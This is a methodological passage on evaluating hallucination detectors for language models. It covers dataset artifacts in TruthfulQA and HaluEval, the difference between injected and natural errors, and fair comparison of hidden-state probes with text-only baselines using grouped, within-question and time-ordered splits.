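Wording is a less stable guide than these results suggest, because the same cue can indicate an error in one dataset and a correct answer in another. In the earlier calculation about Turner, the classifier had learned to treat "probably" as a sign of error. In TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, hedging is slightly more common in the true answers. A classifier trained on one of these sources would therefore interpret hedging the wrong way on the other.

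### Differences created by the dataset

TruthfulQA is among the most widely used tests of truthfulness. In its current form, each question comes with one true and one false answer written in advance, and a model has to choose between them. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, checked whether a classifier could tell the 790 true answers from the 790 false ones without seeing the questions. They used logistic regression on six features of each answer:

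| Feature | AUROC without it |
|---|---|
| Number of negation words, such as "no" or "not" | 0.641 |
| Average word length | 0.690 |
| Share of hedging phrases, such as "probably" | 0.707 |
| Number of words | 0.709 |
| Whether the answer opens with a negation | 0.714 |
| Variety of words (distinct words relative to all words) | 0.718 |
| *All six features together* | *0.715* |

With all six features, the classifier labeled 68.9% of the 1,580 answers correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Both answers to a question always stayed on the same side of the train-test split. Most of the signal came from negation. The opening-negation feature looks useless in the table only because the count of negation words already captures the same information, and removing both features lowered the AUROC to 0.592. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, while "nothing" appears in 61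 true answers and no false ones.

Negation is often appropriate in true answers. If a question asks what happens when someone breaks a superstition, for example, the correct answer is usually that nothing happens. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge this, but they object to such a strong cue in a general test of truthfulness. A model can use it to score above chance without learning anything about superstitions, and a detector trained on these answers can learn to treat "no" as a sign of truth.

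Their remedy, Audit-Prune, removes the question pairs that most reinforce the cues. For each pair, it computes how far apart the true and false answers are on each feature, in standard deviations. It keeps only the gaps that run in the same direction as in the dataset as a whole, and gives the pair the score

b = sum of |classifier's weight for the feature| × |gap on the feature|.

A pair whose true answer contains several negations and whose false answer contains none gets a high score. The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the classifier and repeats until the AUROC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then puts back any removed pair that doesn't push the AUROC over the limit. A limit of 0.53 left 476 of the 790 pairs, and the six-feature classifier's accuracy on them was 52.2%.

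Cleaning changed the mix of topics in the set, as only 1 of 10 pairs about politics and 6 of 22 about superstitions remained. The rankings of 14 language models on the old and new sets had a correlation of 0.915, a little below the average of 0.961 for random subsets of the same size. The procedure also removes only what the six features can detect, so TF-IDF or a fine-tuned encoder might still separate the answers by style even if the score after cleaning is low.

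Some other collections have much larger differences. On the question-answering part of HaluEval, the six features reached an AUROC of 0.973, mainly because the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. On the medical collection MedHallu they reached 0.821, and length alone reached 0.710. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, they scored 0.509, hardly better than chance. On SelfCheckGPT, a collection of sentences that a language model wrote and people then checked, the AUROC was at least 0.578. This suggests that natural mistakes also leave some trace in surface features, but much less than HaluEval's false answers do.

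The HaluEval problem also affects the results on HaluBench, where Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that probes reach about 0.91. They treated HaluBench's answers as freely generated and therefore free of such artifacts. But Namjoo and colleagues found that 10,000 of its 14,900 examples are copied from HaluEval, and on those the six features reach 0.971. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report inconsistent results for their word-overlap measure on HaluBench, with chance performance in the text but 0.77 in the main results table. The 0.91 is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects anything beyond the length of the answer. In a more informative experiment, one of their probes scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own.

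### What a probe can do with the answer alone

In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura tested whether probes for retrieval systems use the documents. These probes are trained by "teacher forcing", in which a model reads a ready-made answer while the researcher records its hidden states. They gave the model one of three inputs: the answer alone, the question and the answer, or the question, the documents and the answer. An answer is grounded or hallucinated only relative to the documents, so a probe that checks for grounding should need all three parts.

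They report the results as AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. To get this curve, one lowers the detector's threshold step by step and plots precision against recall. AUPRC is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 1, while random scores give an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, so a researcher has to compare any result with that baseline. The share of the signal that the answer alone provides is then

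(AUPRC with the answer alone − baseline) ÷ (AUPRC with the full input − baseline).

On PHANTOM, a set of questions about long financial documents, the probe's AUPRC with the full input was 0.97, and the answer alone accounted for 80.6% of the signal above the baseline. If half of the answers were hallucinated, the answer alone would give an AUPRC of 0.5 + 0.806 × 0.47 = 0.88. The documents and the question added some signal, but a user who saw only the 0.97 would greatly overestimate how much the probe checks answers against the documents.

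The problem was worst in a test set where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the false answers. It was given the question, the documents and the correct answer, and asked for false answers of specific types. A probe on the answer alone did nearly as well on this set as one with the full input. On TruthfulQA, where people wrote the answers and there are no documents, the answer alone was much less predictive, and adding the question helped modestly but consistently. This fits the six-feature results, in which TruthfulQA also leaked far less than HaluEval.

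Magata and Shimomura ran two controls to rule out a fault in their procedure. The shuffled-label control assigns labels to the answers at random before training, so a probe that still scored well on the real labels would have to be getting them through a leak. The hash-answer control replaces each answer with a hash, a meaningless string that is always the same for the same text. This preserves the identity of the answer but destroys its wording. The two controls indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers and not from a simple leak.

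An answer-only probe reads the model's hidden states, so it is not quite a text-only baseline. Those states may contain information from training that marks an answer as implausible, even without the question. The audit therefore shows that the probe gains little from the documents, but it doesn't show that counting words would work as well.

Namjoo and colleagues come closer to showing that such classifiers pick up style. They trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language and embedding models, using TruthfulQA's answers, and tested them on 131 new questions about misconceptions. The false answers to these questions were long, hedged and full of negations, while the true ones were short, plain assertions. The six-feature classifier chose the wrong answer every time. A classifier on the hidden states of Llama 3.2 3B chose the true answer in only 26.7% of pairs, well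 below the 50% expected by chance, so it must have learned much the same cues. When the researchers trained it on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA, it reached 45.0%. Cleaning the training data gave a statistically clear improvement for five of the nine models. It made no clear difference for any model on 131 ordinary factual questions, whose answers nobody had deliberately styled.

### Injected and natural errors

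Researchers often plant errors to get reliable labels, since they then know exactly where each mistake is. But a planted error can differ in its text from one that a model makes on its own. The clearest comparison comes from a related task, finding the step at which an AI agent's run went wrong. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), Xu and Gao studied 468 failed runs, 148 with an injected error and 320 that failed naturally. They used two classifiers, one based on the words of each step and the other only on structure, meaning the step's position and length, who produced it, and whether it was marked as a thought or an action.

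On injected errors, the word classifier found the faulty step in 64.2% of runs, and the structural classifier, which uses each step's position and length, found it in 44.6%. On natural errors, the word classifier's rate fell to 58.1% and the structural classifier's rose to 63.1%. The wording of a step still carries some information about natural errors, but no more than its position and length do.

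A smaller test on a different selection of runs included a hidden-state probe and the language model GPT-4.1. These are the shares of runs in which each method found the faulty step:

| | 108 injected errors | 55 natural errors | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, current step only | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Hidden-state probe | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

TF-IDF and GPT-4.1 tie overall only because two-thirds of the errors were injected. The probe's first place also depends on this mix, so reading hidden states did not avoid the problem. Some of the gap between injected and natural errors could be due to the type of task, since all the coding failures were injected. Among the 68 failures in general agent tasks, the gap shrank to 12.5 points for TF-IDF and 8.5 for the probe, and neither gap was statistically clear.

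In another benchmark, injecting errors left an even clearer trace. Xu and Gao found that in 310 of 311 runs of a text-game agent, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore located the error 99.7% of the time, regardless of what the reasoning said. Language models fine-tuned on these runs scored about as well, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in plausible reasoning after the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the benchmark, lost at most 9 points.

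Planting errors doesn't always create a difference in style. Azaria and Mitchell's template swaps left the form of the sentence unchanged but produced many absurd statements. When a model is asked to invent errors, their content is more realistic, but the model may write them in a recognisable way.

### When a shortcut is worth using

One could argue that a monitor only needs to find errors, so a shortcut that also works in deployment is worth keeping even if it is called spurious. For example, a company whose system handles the same mix of tasks as RAGTruth could send every data-to-text answer to a reviewer. About 82% of those answers would contain a hallucination, and the company would catch more than half of all hallucinations without access to the model's internals.

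This reply is right when the shortcut comes from the model's own behaviour and the questions stay similar. The data-to-text rule meets the first condition because models produced the hallucinations in RAGTruth. If the company switched to summaries alone, the rule would fail the second condition and its AUROC would drop to 0.5. The length cue in HaluEval fails the first condition because it comes from how the false answers were written. A monitor that relied on it would mostly flag long answers, whether or not they were wrong.

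Seo and colleagues go further and claim that question-side shortcuts don't generalise to practical use. Their evidence is the drop in AUROC on new subjects, which is a good reason not to trust the shortcuts when users ask about something new. But many systems get questions on the same subjects every day, and for those the results on familiar subjects are more relevant. A benchmark collected at a single time can't show how long the subjects and the model's weaknesses stay the same.

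Even a lasting shortcut may be useless for finding individual errors. A classifier that has learned that the model is bad at history can send all history answers to a reviewer, but it can't identify which of them are wrong. The AUROC within each subject or task measures that ability, which is why Dubanowska and colleagues recommend checking a detector against naive rules based on features of the dataset.

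The reply also doesn't support claims about what a probe detects, since a probe that does well only because history questions are hard may be useful without detecting anything about the model's knowledge.

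## How to compare a text-only classifier with a hidden-state probe

Suppose a probe reaches an AUROC of 0.83 and a text-only baseline reaches 0.78. The probe may have found something in the hidden states that the baseline couldn't get from the text. But it may also have had access to more of the answer, had more tuning, or recognised test questions from its training data. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, object that recent work on probes changes the features, the training data and the evaluation all at once, which hides the cause of any improvement. To attribute a difference to the hidden states, a researcher has to keep everything else the same:

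1. Collect a set of answers and label each one right or wrong.
2. Choose the token at which to record the hidden state, and cut the text at the same token.
3. Divide the answers into training, validation and test data, keeping all answers to one question together.
4. Fit the text classifier and the probe on the training data, and tune both equally hard on the validation data.
5. Fit a third detector that uses the text and the hidden states together.
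6. Score all three once on the test data, over all answers and within questions.
7. Estimate how much the differences would vary with another sample of questions.

### Cutting the text at the same token

A hidden state depends on all the text up to and including its token, and on nothing after it. The baseline should therefore get the question, any documents or instructions, and the answer through that token.

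If the baseline and the probe have access to different text, that difference alone can decide which one wins. A baseline that gets only the question about the 27th US president can't tell whether the model answered Taft or Roosevelt, but a probe on the last token of the answer can. The probe could win even if its hidden state contained only the name, which is in the visible text. The baseline has the advantage if it gets the full answer while the probe is placed at the end of the question, before the answer. Kazei avoided both problems by recording hidden states just before the first token of the answer and building the baselines from the question.

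Even a matched cut can leak information if its position depends on the label. An early test in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* cut each solution to a school maths problem just before the correct number or the marker that introduces the final answer, whichever came first. This kept the correct number out of the text but made the text's length depend on the answer key. On a logic task, the same study cut the text at the final-answer line. An audit found 871 of 1,557 answers had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so a detector could succeed by checking a finished answer. The later 48-token test used only answers that had not yet stated a conclusion.

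### Using the same labels and the same tuning

Both detectors also need to predict the same thing. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in multi-step arithmetic problems and trained a probe to detect them. The probe reached an AUROC above 0.98 on all five model variants. When they used it to predict whether a planted error would make the final answer wrong, it scored between 0.47 and 0.53, about chance. The 0.98 therefore can't be meaningfully compared with a text classifier's score at predicting wrong answers. Goel and colleagues also computed all six of their baseline signals from token probabilities, although the planted number was visible in the text.

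Researchers often search many layers for the best probe but leave the text baseline at its default settings. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), a study of whether hidden states reflect how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, tuned three text classifiers separately. The best penalty setting was 1 for TF-IDF, 100 for one text encoder and 1,000 for another. The hidden-state classifier used 100, so applying the same setting to TF-IDF would have made the penalty 100 times its best value.

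A researcher who tests a probe on 29 layers and reports the best test score gives the probe 29 chances to score well by luck. Choosing the layer on validation data removes this advantage.

### Keeping related answers together

Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of 100 questions. The model answers correctly nine times out of ten on each of 50 easy questions and once out of ten on each of 50 hard ones, so half of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The researcher then randomly assigns each answer to the training set with 80% probability and to the test set otherwise. Nearly every test answer will have other answers to the same question in the training set, because the chance that all nine others also land in the test set is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

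A classifier can now memorise how often the model failed each question. In 81% of the pairs used to calculate AUROC, the wrong answer comes from a hard question and the right one from an easy question, so the classifier ranks them correctly. In another 18%, the two answers come from equally hard questions, so their scores tie. Its AUROC is therefore 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90, although it has learned nothing that would help with a new question.

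A grouped split prevents this leakage by putting all ten answers to a question on the same side. Groups may need to include more than one question, for example when several questions concern the same person or come from the same template. If the test is meant to cover later answers, the training answers must also predate the test answers. Leakage can bias the comparison because one detector may recognise repeated questions more easily than the other.

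In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) used a probe to detect cases in which a model prefers an outdated fact, such as the name of a former chief executive, although it can produce the newer fact if the question mentions a date. This is a narrower target than wrong answers in general. The data covered 8,746 changes of office-holder, often with several for the same company, country or team. In the original split, records about one subject could appear in both training and test data. They corrected this by keeping all records about a subject in the same part of the data, along with records about any other subject with an identical name.

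| Model | AUROC, original split | AUROC, subjects kept apart | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 0.601 | 0.467 | −0.134 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.628 | 0.571 | −0.057 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.687 | 0.657 | −0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.626 | 0.598 | −0.028 |

Repeated subjects may not account for the whole drop. The original procedure also used the test data to fit the step that converts the probe's scores into probabilities, and the correction fixed both faults at once. The largest drop, for Qwen-2.5-1.5B, is also uncertain because the corrected test set contained only 32 positive cases. Even so, the probe showed little ability to detect these conflicts after the correction.

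Grouping doesn't always change the result. When Goel and colleagues kept all versions of each arithmetic problem together, the AUROC for detecting planted errors changed by at most 0.003. But a researcher can't know whether grouping matters without running the grouped split.

### Leaks from the answer key

Text-only baselines can benefit from leakage as well. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) used TF-IDF features and checks such as whether the stated equations are true to detect wrong maths solutions by LLaMA-2-7B-chat. Hegde reports in an appendix that one version mistakenly included the number of steps in the reference solution as a feature, which raised the detector's AUROC from 0.717 to 0.791. The number of steps probably indicates how hard a problem is, but a monitor in use has no reference solution. This error would change the result of a comparison with a probe whose AUROC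 was 0.75, because the probe would beat only the corrected baseline.

Hegde also found a grouping error. The data contained first attempts and retries, and a random split could put a first attempt in the training data and the retry in the test data. Keeping them together lowered the accuracy of a classifier that identifies the type of error from 0.657 to 0.613. The AUROC for detecting wrong answers barely changed, from 0.752 to 0.753. The same leak had therefore inflated one result and left the other alone, so a check on one target doesn't clear another. (These figures come from different intermediate versions of the detector and aren't comparable with its final test AUROC of 0.741.)

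Tuning on the test set caused a milder leak. Hegde combined the detector with a second check of each solution and chose the weight that gave the highest AUROC on the test set, 0.778. Equal weights give 0.773. The difference is small, but Hegde still treats the result as exploratory because the test data influenced the choice of weight.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A grouped split stops a classifier from memorising questions, but the classifier can still recognise that a new question is hard. In the example with 100 questions, a classifier that did this perfectly would score 0.90 even if it couldn't distinguish between any two answers to the same question.

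Within-question pairs test that ability. Each pair consists of a right and a wrong answer to one question, so the question's difficulty is the same for both. A detector that gets only the question ties on every pair and scores exactly 0.5. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, shows how the usual AUROC combines the two kinds of comparison:

pooled AUROC = λ × AUROC within questions + (1 − λ) × AUROC between questions,

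where λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same question. In the example, each question has 9 × 1 = 9 such pairs. That makes 900 out of 500 × 500 = 250,000, so λ is 0.36%. If the question-only classifier suddenly ranked every within-question pair correctly, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0036 × 0.5, or about 0.002.

Real data can be nearly as lopsided. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) evaluates measures of token certainty on several answers per question, and on average 99.05% of the pairs of right and wrong answers came from different questions. One of the measures, the logit gap, had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, with 0.801 on pairs from different questions and only 0.583 on pairs from the same question.

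Bulut found an even larger difference in a close reconstruction of a published probe experiment. After four tokens of reasoning, the probe's AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems. In another analysis, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1. A classifier can therefore get a high pooled score without any information about how a particular attempt is going.

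Within-question pairs include only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so a question it always answers with "Roosevelt" contributes no pairs. Questions with a more even mix also count for more, because five right and five wrong answers make 25 pairs, while nine right and one wrong make only 9. Researchers can correct the weighting by scoring each question separately and averaging the scores, but the test still excludes mistakes the model makes every time.

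Many datasets have only one answer per question, so they have no such pairs. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) offers a substitute. It measures a question's difficulty by how many of three other models solved it, and calculates AUROC only among questions with the same count. Under this restriction, a model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74, and the paper's own method had 0.79. Difficulty can still vary within each group, although the paper treats it as constant. Questions that all three other models solved can differ in how hard they are for the fourth, and a detector can use that difference.

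### Measuring the gain over text

The gain over text is

AUROC of a detector using text and hidden states − AUROC of the text-only baseline.

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's does not show how much hidden states add to the baseline. The difference can be zero even when the two catch different errors and work better together. A probe may also beat a weak baseline but add little to a better one. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, adding hidden states to a baseline of text length and token confidence raised the score by 0.095 on 599 logic questions. The gain fell to 0.032 (95% interval −0.031 to 0.098) when the baseline also included proof depth and prompt length.

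Adding hidden-state features can also make predictions worse. Bulut first predicted whether a model could solve a problem within 4,096 tokens from features of the problem alone, then added 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens of reasoning, including some from hidden states. The AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.78 because, with little training data, the extra features gave the classifier more ways to fit noise. Fitting the text classifier and the probe separately, then combining only their two scores, can reduce this problem. The researcher should fit the combination on scores for answers not used to train either detector, because scores on training answers are unrealistically accurate.

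### Estimating the uncertainty

A paired bootstrap estimates how much the gain depends on the particular test questions:

1. Draw questions at random from the test set, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all the answers to each drawn question, and calculate the AUROC of both detectors on them.
3. Subtract one AUROC from the other and record the difference.
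4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences form the confidence interval.

The procedure draws whole questions because answers to the same question are not independent. It's called "paired" because it scores both detectors on the same sample each time. A hard sample tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them varies less than it would with separate samples.

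A paired comparison can change the conclusion. Suppose the baseline scores 0.80 and the combined detector scores 0.83, each score has a standard error of 0.02, and the correlation between the scores is 0.8. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.02² × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.013, which gives an interval for the difference of roughly 0.005 to 0.055. Treating the scores as independent would more than double the standard error and give an interval from −0.025 to 0.085, which includes zero. The detectors' separate intervals also overlap, so readers who compare only those intervals could miss a real gain.

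The interval reflects only the variation from the choice of test questions. It leaves out the variation that would come from training the detectors on other data, because the fitted detectors stay fixed.

A wide interval that includes zero isn't evidence of no gain. In Bulut's main test, early signals raised the AUROC for predicting a correct solution from 0.83 to 0.85, with an interval for the gain from −0.054 to 0.167. With only 17 test problems, the data are compatible with both a useful gain and a loss. Even a clear gain could have come from the text of the reasoning, because the baseline used only the problem.

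Researchers who run many comparisons also need to correct for false positives. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The Holm correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. With p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. Only the 0.01 counts as significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and the procedure stops there.

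### A model protocol from story prediction

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) follow most of these steps, but they predict story events rather than wrong answers. They generated 500 stories with each of four models. Another model marked the main events and labelled whether each changed a character's inner state, a relationship or the outside world. At the end of one event, a probe and several text classifiers predicted these labels for later events.

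For each model, Jung and colleagues used 300 stories for training, 100 for validation and 100 for testing, with no story in more than one set. They ended the classifiers' text at the exact character where they recorded the hidden state, and dropped any position where the recorded token already contained the start of later story text. Their two main text classifiers used embeddings with 3,072 numbers, a size chosen to be closer to that of the hidden states. One embedded the whole story so far, and the other averaged the embeddings of its parts. The probe and the text classifiers used the same kind of logistic regression and tried the same five penalty strengths. The researchers chose the penalties and the layer using validation data.

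They measured average precision instead of AUROC and compared the probe with the better of the two text classifiers. They bootstrapped by resampling whole stories, choosing the better text score again in each sample. They claimed an advantage only if the probe beat both classifiers after a Holm correction over 120 tests. It did so for the next event in all four models, by 0.041 to 0.090, but not for any later event. The corrected p-value was 0.012 in all eight next-event comparisons. This is the lowest value possible with 10,000 samples, because the smallest uncorrected p-value is 1/10,001 and the correction multiplies it by 120.

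A study of wrong answers could adopt nearly all of this. It would also need to test a detector that combines the probe with the text classifier, because Jung and colleagues compare the two only separately and so don't measure how much the probe adds to text. If the study has several answers per question, it could also compare pairs of answers to the same question.

### What a win over one text classifier means

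Jung and colleagues caution that their result doesn't show that the text lacks the information. In their data, a third text classifier, which embedded only the last three sentences, did better on the next event than either main classifier for three of the four models. It still did worse than the probe, but the size of the probe's lead depended on how the researchers represented the text.

A model computes its hidden states from the text, so anyone with the full text and a copy of the model can reproduce them, apart from small rounding differences, unless a fault disturbed the original computation. If a probe outperforms a text-only classifier, then that particular classifier, with the training data it had, failed to extract something that was easier to get from the hidden states. A larger text classifier might succeed. In the 48-token test, for example, a fine-tuned language model predicted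 correctness about as well as the probe.

A probe's gain over a simple text classifier can still be useful. If the model is already running, a linear probe may take much less compute than a second language model, and someone choosing a monitor may care only about that. But claims about what the model "knows" also need a comparison with stronger text classifiers, such as a fine-tuned encoder or a capable language model. If a linear probe adds nothing, the hidden states may still contain information that another probe could extract.

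### A checklist for published comparisons

- **Target:** Do both detectors predict wrong answers, or does one predict something related, such as a planted error?
- **Text:** Does the baseline get everything up to the token where the researchers recorded the hidden state?
- **Answer key:** Does any feature, or the place where the text ends, depend on the reference answer?
- **Split:** Are all answers to one question on the same side, along with close variants of the question?
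- **Tuning:** Did the researchers choose the layer and all settings without using the test data, and did they tune the baseline as carefully as the probe?
- **Baselines:** How strong is the best text classifier, and can it relate the answer to the question?
- **Difficulty:** Is there a result for right and wrong answers to the same question, and how many questions does it cover?
- **Gain:** Do the researchers report what hidden states add to the text, with an interval from resampling whole questions and a correction for the number of tests?

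## Fitting the baseline only on earlier data

A comparison can pass every check on that list even if its training and test answers come from the same months. That overlap in time gives the detector an advantage that a monitor in use never has, because the monitor judges answers the model writes after the monitor is finished. Past-only fitting reproduces the conditions of use by requiring that everything a detector learns, whether it reads text or hidden states, comes from data and labels that were available before the test period began.

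Most researchers follow this rule for the classifier's weights, since they know not to train on the test set. The rule is easier to break in other parts of the baseline, such as the vocabulary, the alarm threshold or a pretrained text encoder.

### What a baseline can learn from later answers

Suppose a researcher has a year of labelled answers and wants to test a text-only baseline on 100 of those from December. A new software library comes out on 1 December, and the model handles it badly. In the test set, the model answered incorrectly on 40 of the 50 questions that name the library and 10 of the 50 that don't.

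The researcher first fits the baseline on a random split of the whole year. Other December answers about the library land in the training data, so the baseline learns to give a high score to any text with the library's name and a low score to everything else. The test set has 50 wrong and 50 right answers, which make 2,500 pairs:

| Wrong answer is about | Right answer is about | Pairs | Result |
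|---|---|---|---|
| The library (40) | Something else (40) | 1,600 | Won |
| The library (40) | The library (10) | 400 | Tied |
| Something else (10) | Something else (40) | 400 | Tied |
| Something else (10) | The library (10) | 100 | Lost |

The AUROC is (1,600 + ½ × 800) ÷ 2,500 = 0.80.

The researcher then fits the same kind of classifier only on answers from January to November. The library's name does not appear in that data. If nothing else in the text distinguishes right from wrong answers, this baseline gives all 100 the same score, so every pair is tied and the AUROC is 0.50.

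A grouped split would not have removed the difference, because the training questions about the library differ from the test questions. The 0.80 correctly measures how well the first baseline ranks these answers, but nobody could have built that baseline on 1 December. The past-only baseline would catch up in January, when the researcher could refit it with December's labels.

### When the probe and the baseline get different data

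A probe can learn about the library from later data too. Suppose that a probe scores 0.65 on the same test set when the researcher fits it on the past, perhaps because the hidden states reflect that a name is unfamiliar, and 0.82 when the researcher fits it on the random split. The probe's lead over the baseline then depends on how the researcher fitted each of them:

| | Past-only baseline (0.50) | Random-split baseline (0.80) |
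|---|---|---|
| Past-only probe (0.65) | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| Random-split probe (0.82) | +0.32 | +0.02 |

If both detectors are fitted only on past data, the probe leads by 0.15. If the past-only probe is compared with a random-split baseline, the probe looks 0.15 worse, although it would have been the better monitor in December. Comparing a random-split probe with a past-only baseline overstates the probe's lead, which grows to 0.32, with 0.17 of that coming from fitting the probe on December's answers.

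The text baseline can be fitted on later data than the probe by accident, for instance when a researcher takes a probe trained months ago and fits a new text classifier to all the data now available. Using a random split for both detectors treats them equally, and it is a reasonable way to test whether hidden states add anything when both are trained on questions similar to the test questions. It doesn't show which monitor would have worked better on new questions.

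There is some evidence that probes do learn from time markers. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes for a related target, whether a fact a model has learned is now out of date. A fact can only go out of date after the model's training ends, so late years in the prompt were a strong clue, and an unconstrained probe partly detected which year the prompt mentioned. This raised its AUROC to at least 0.94, compared with 0.83 to 0.95 once the researchers controlled for the year. The probe's use of the year also led them to the wrong layer in five of the six models.

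### The procedure

To apply the rule, a researcher needs two dates for every answer: when the model wrote it and when its label became available.

1. Put the answers in order of the date on which the model wrote them.
2. Choose a cut, such as the end of May.
3. Leave a gap after the cut, such as June, so that the labels for May's answers have time to arrive. The test period starts after the gap, in July.
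4. Fit the text classifier, the probe and the combined detector on answers from before the cut, including every setting and preprocessing step. Drop any answer whose label was still missing when the test period began.
5. Score all the detectors on July's answers.
6. Move the cut, the gap and the test period forward by one month, refit everything and repeat.

*Predicting Emerging Topics from Outliers* (2026), a study of whether unusual articles are early signs of a new topic, uses a version of this without a gap between the training and test periods. At each cutoff *t*, the model trains on all articles dated up to *t* and makes predictions for those dated after *t* and up to *t* + *W*, where *W* is the length of the test window. The cutoff then moves forward by *W*, so each test article gets exactly one prediction, from a model trained only on earlier articles.

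The gap makes the detectors a month older than they might need to be. If labels arrive within a day, a one-day gap is enough. A longer gap can still be useful if users often ask nearly the same question several times in a few weeks, because it keeps most of those repeats from falling on both sides of the cut.

It is best to calculate the AUROC separately for each test window. If the windows are pooled, many of the pairs being compared will contain one score from July's detector and one from September's. The two detectors may use the scale differently, and a detector could also get credit for a general rise in errors between the months. Separate results also show how much performance varies over time, which a single split by date can't show.

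### Vocabulary, scaling and model choice

Computing TF-IDF's vocabulary and idf values from the whole dataset leaks information from later texts into the baseline, even though the computation uses no labels. For example, a word that occurs in 9 of 1,000 earlier texts has an idf of 5.61. If the researcher adds 1,000 later texts and the word occurs in 491 of them, its idf falls to ln(2001/501) + 1 = 2.38. The word is then weighted as a common word even in the earlier texts, where it was rare.

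Even with a shared vocabulary, a word that occurs in none of the training texts, such as the December library, gets a weight of zero, because the weight has no effect on the training loss and the L2 penalty shrinks it to zero. If a word occurs in exactly one earlier text, Kazei's settings drop it when only the earlier texts count, but keep it when it also occurs in a later one, and the classifier can then give it a weight. These effects are probably smaller than the effect of training on later labels, and they are easy to avoid by computing the vocabulary and idf from the training texts and applying them unchanged to later ones.

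The same goes for scaling, which subtracts each feature's average and divides the result by its standard deviation. If answers get longer over the year, an average that includes December already reflects that change. Probes often need more of this preparation than text classifiers do. For example, the main probe in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reduced the hidden states to 16 principal components, the directions along which they vary most. These directions depend on the data, so they too should be computed only from earlier data.

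Researchers also use data to choose a layer, a penalty or a type of classifier. This validation data should come from before the test period and preferably from after the training data, so that researchers pick detectors that work on newer items. *AssayBench* (2026), a benchmark on the results of genetic screening experiments, uses experiments published before 2021 for training, those from 2021 for validation and those from after 2021 for testing.

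A random split can lead researchers to choose the wrong model. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compares six models that predict how much fuel a ship uses. The researchers trained them on 80% of the records and tested them on the rest, first with random splits and then with the earliest 80% as training data. Under the random splits, the models based on decision trees outperformed the other family of models, and every model did about as well on the test data as on the training data, which would normally be reassuring. Under the split by date, the tree-based models did much worse on the test data, and the other family outperformed them.

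A random split can also hide a difference in accuracy between two methods. Gupta (2026), in *Spend Classification Without Leakage*, tested classifiers that assign a product code to short descriptions of government purchases. Public agencies buy the same things repeatedly, so under a random split about 61% of the test descriptions also appeared in the training data. With that split, on one of two datasets, a method that copies the code of the most similar training description did about as well as a fine-tuned language model. Under each of three stricter splits, including one by date, the language model was 2.3 to 3.6 points more accurate.

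Gupta also checked the stricter estimates against real use. The best simple classifier for California's purchases correctly classified 56.0% of the descriptions it had seen in training and 31.9% of the new ones. In a commercial system, human reviewers accepted 32.4% of the suggestions for comparable new descriptions. Acceptance by a reviewer isn't quite the same as accuracy, and the system served other organisations with their own product codes. Even so, accuracy on new descriptions was a much better guide to performance in use than accuracy on repeated ones.

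### Thresholds and calibration

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so a study can have a sound AUROC and still report a recall or false-alarm rate that nobody could have achieved. Suppose a researcher sets a threshold that flags 10% of the correct answers from before July. In July, the model starts writing longer answers, and the same threshold flags 18% of the correct ones. If the researcher instead picks the threshold on July's data, the false-alarm rate is 10% by construction, and the results don't show the increase.

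Calibration turns a detector's scores into probabilities, so that about 30% of the answers given a probability of 0.3 are wrong. It usually keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same, or changes only slightly if the method merges some scores into ties. The probabilities can still seem more accurate than they are.

*How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) compares a random split with testing on the next day's data for click-through rate (CTR) models, which predict whether a user will click on an item. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. For a logistic regression, the error under the random split was only 55% of the error on the next day's data. For two neural networks, it was 55% and 74%. The random split also raised the AUROC by about 0.014.

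With a different start date, however, the AUROC was nearly the same under both splits. The calibration error under the random split was 52% of the next-day error for the logistic regression, but 96% and 117% for the neural networks. Only the logistic regression looked too well calibrated with both start dates, so the size of the bias can depend on the model and the day.

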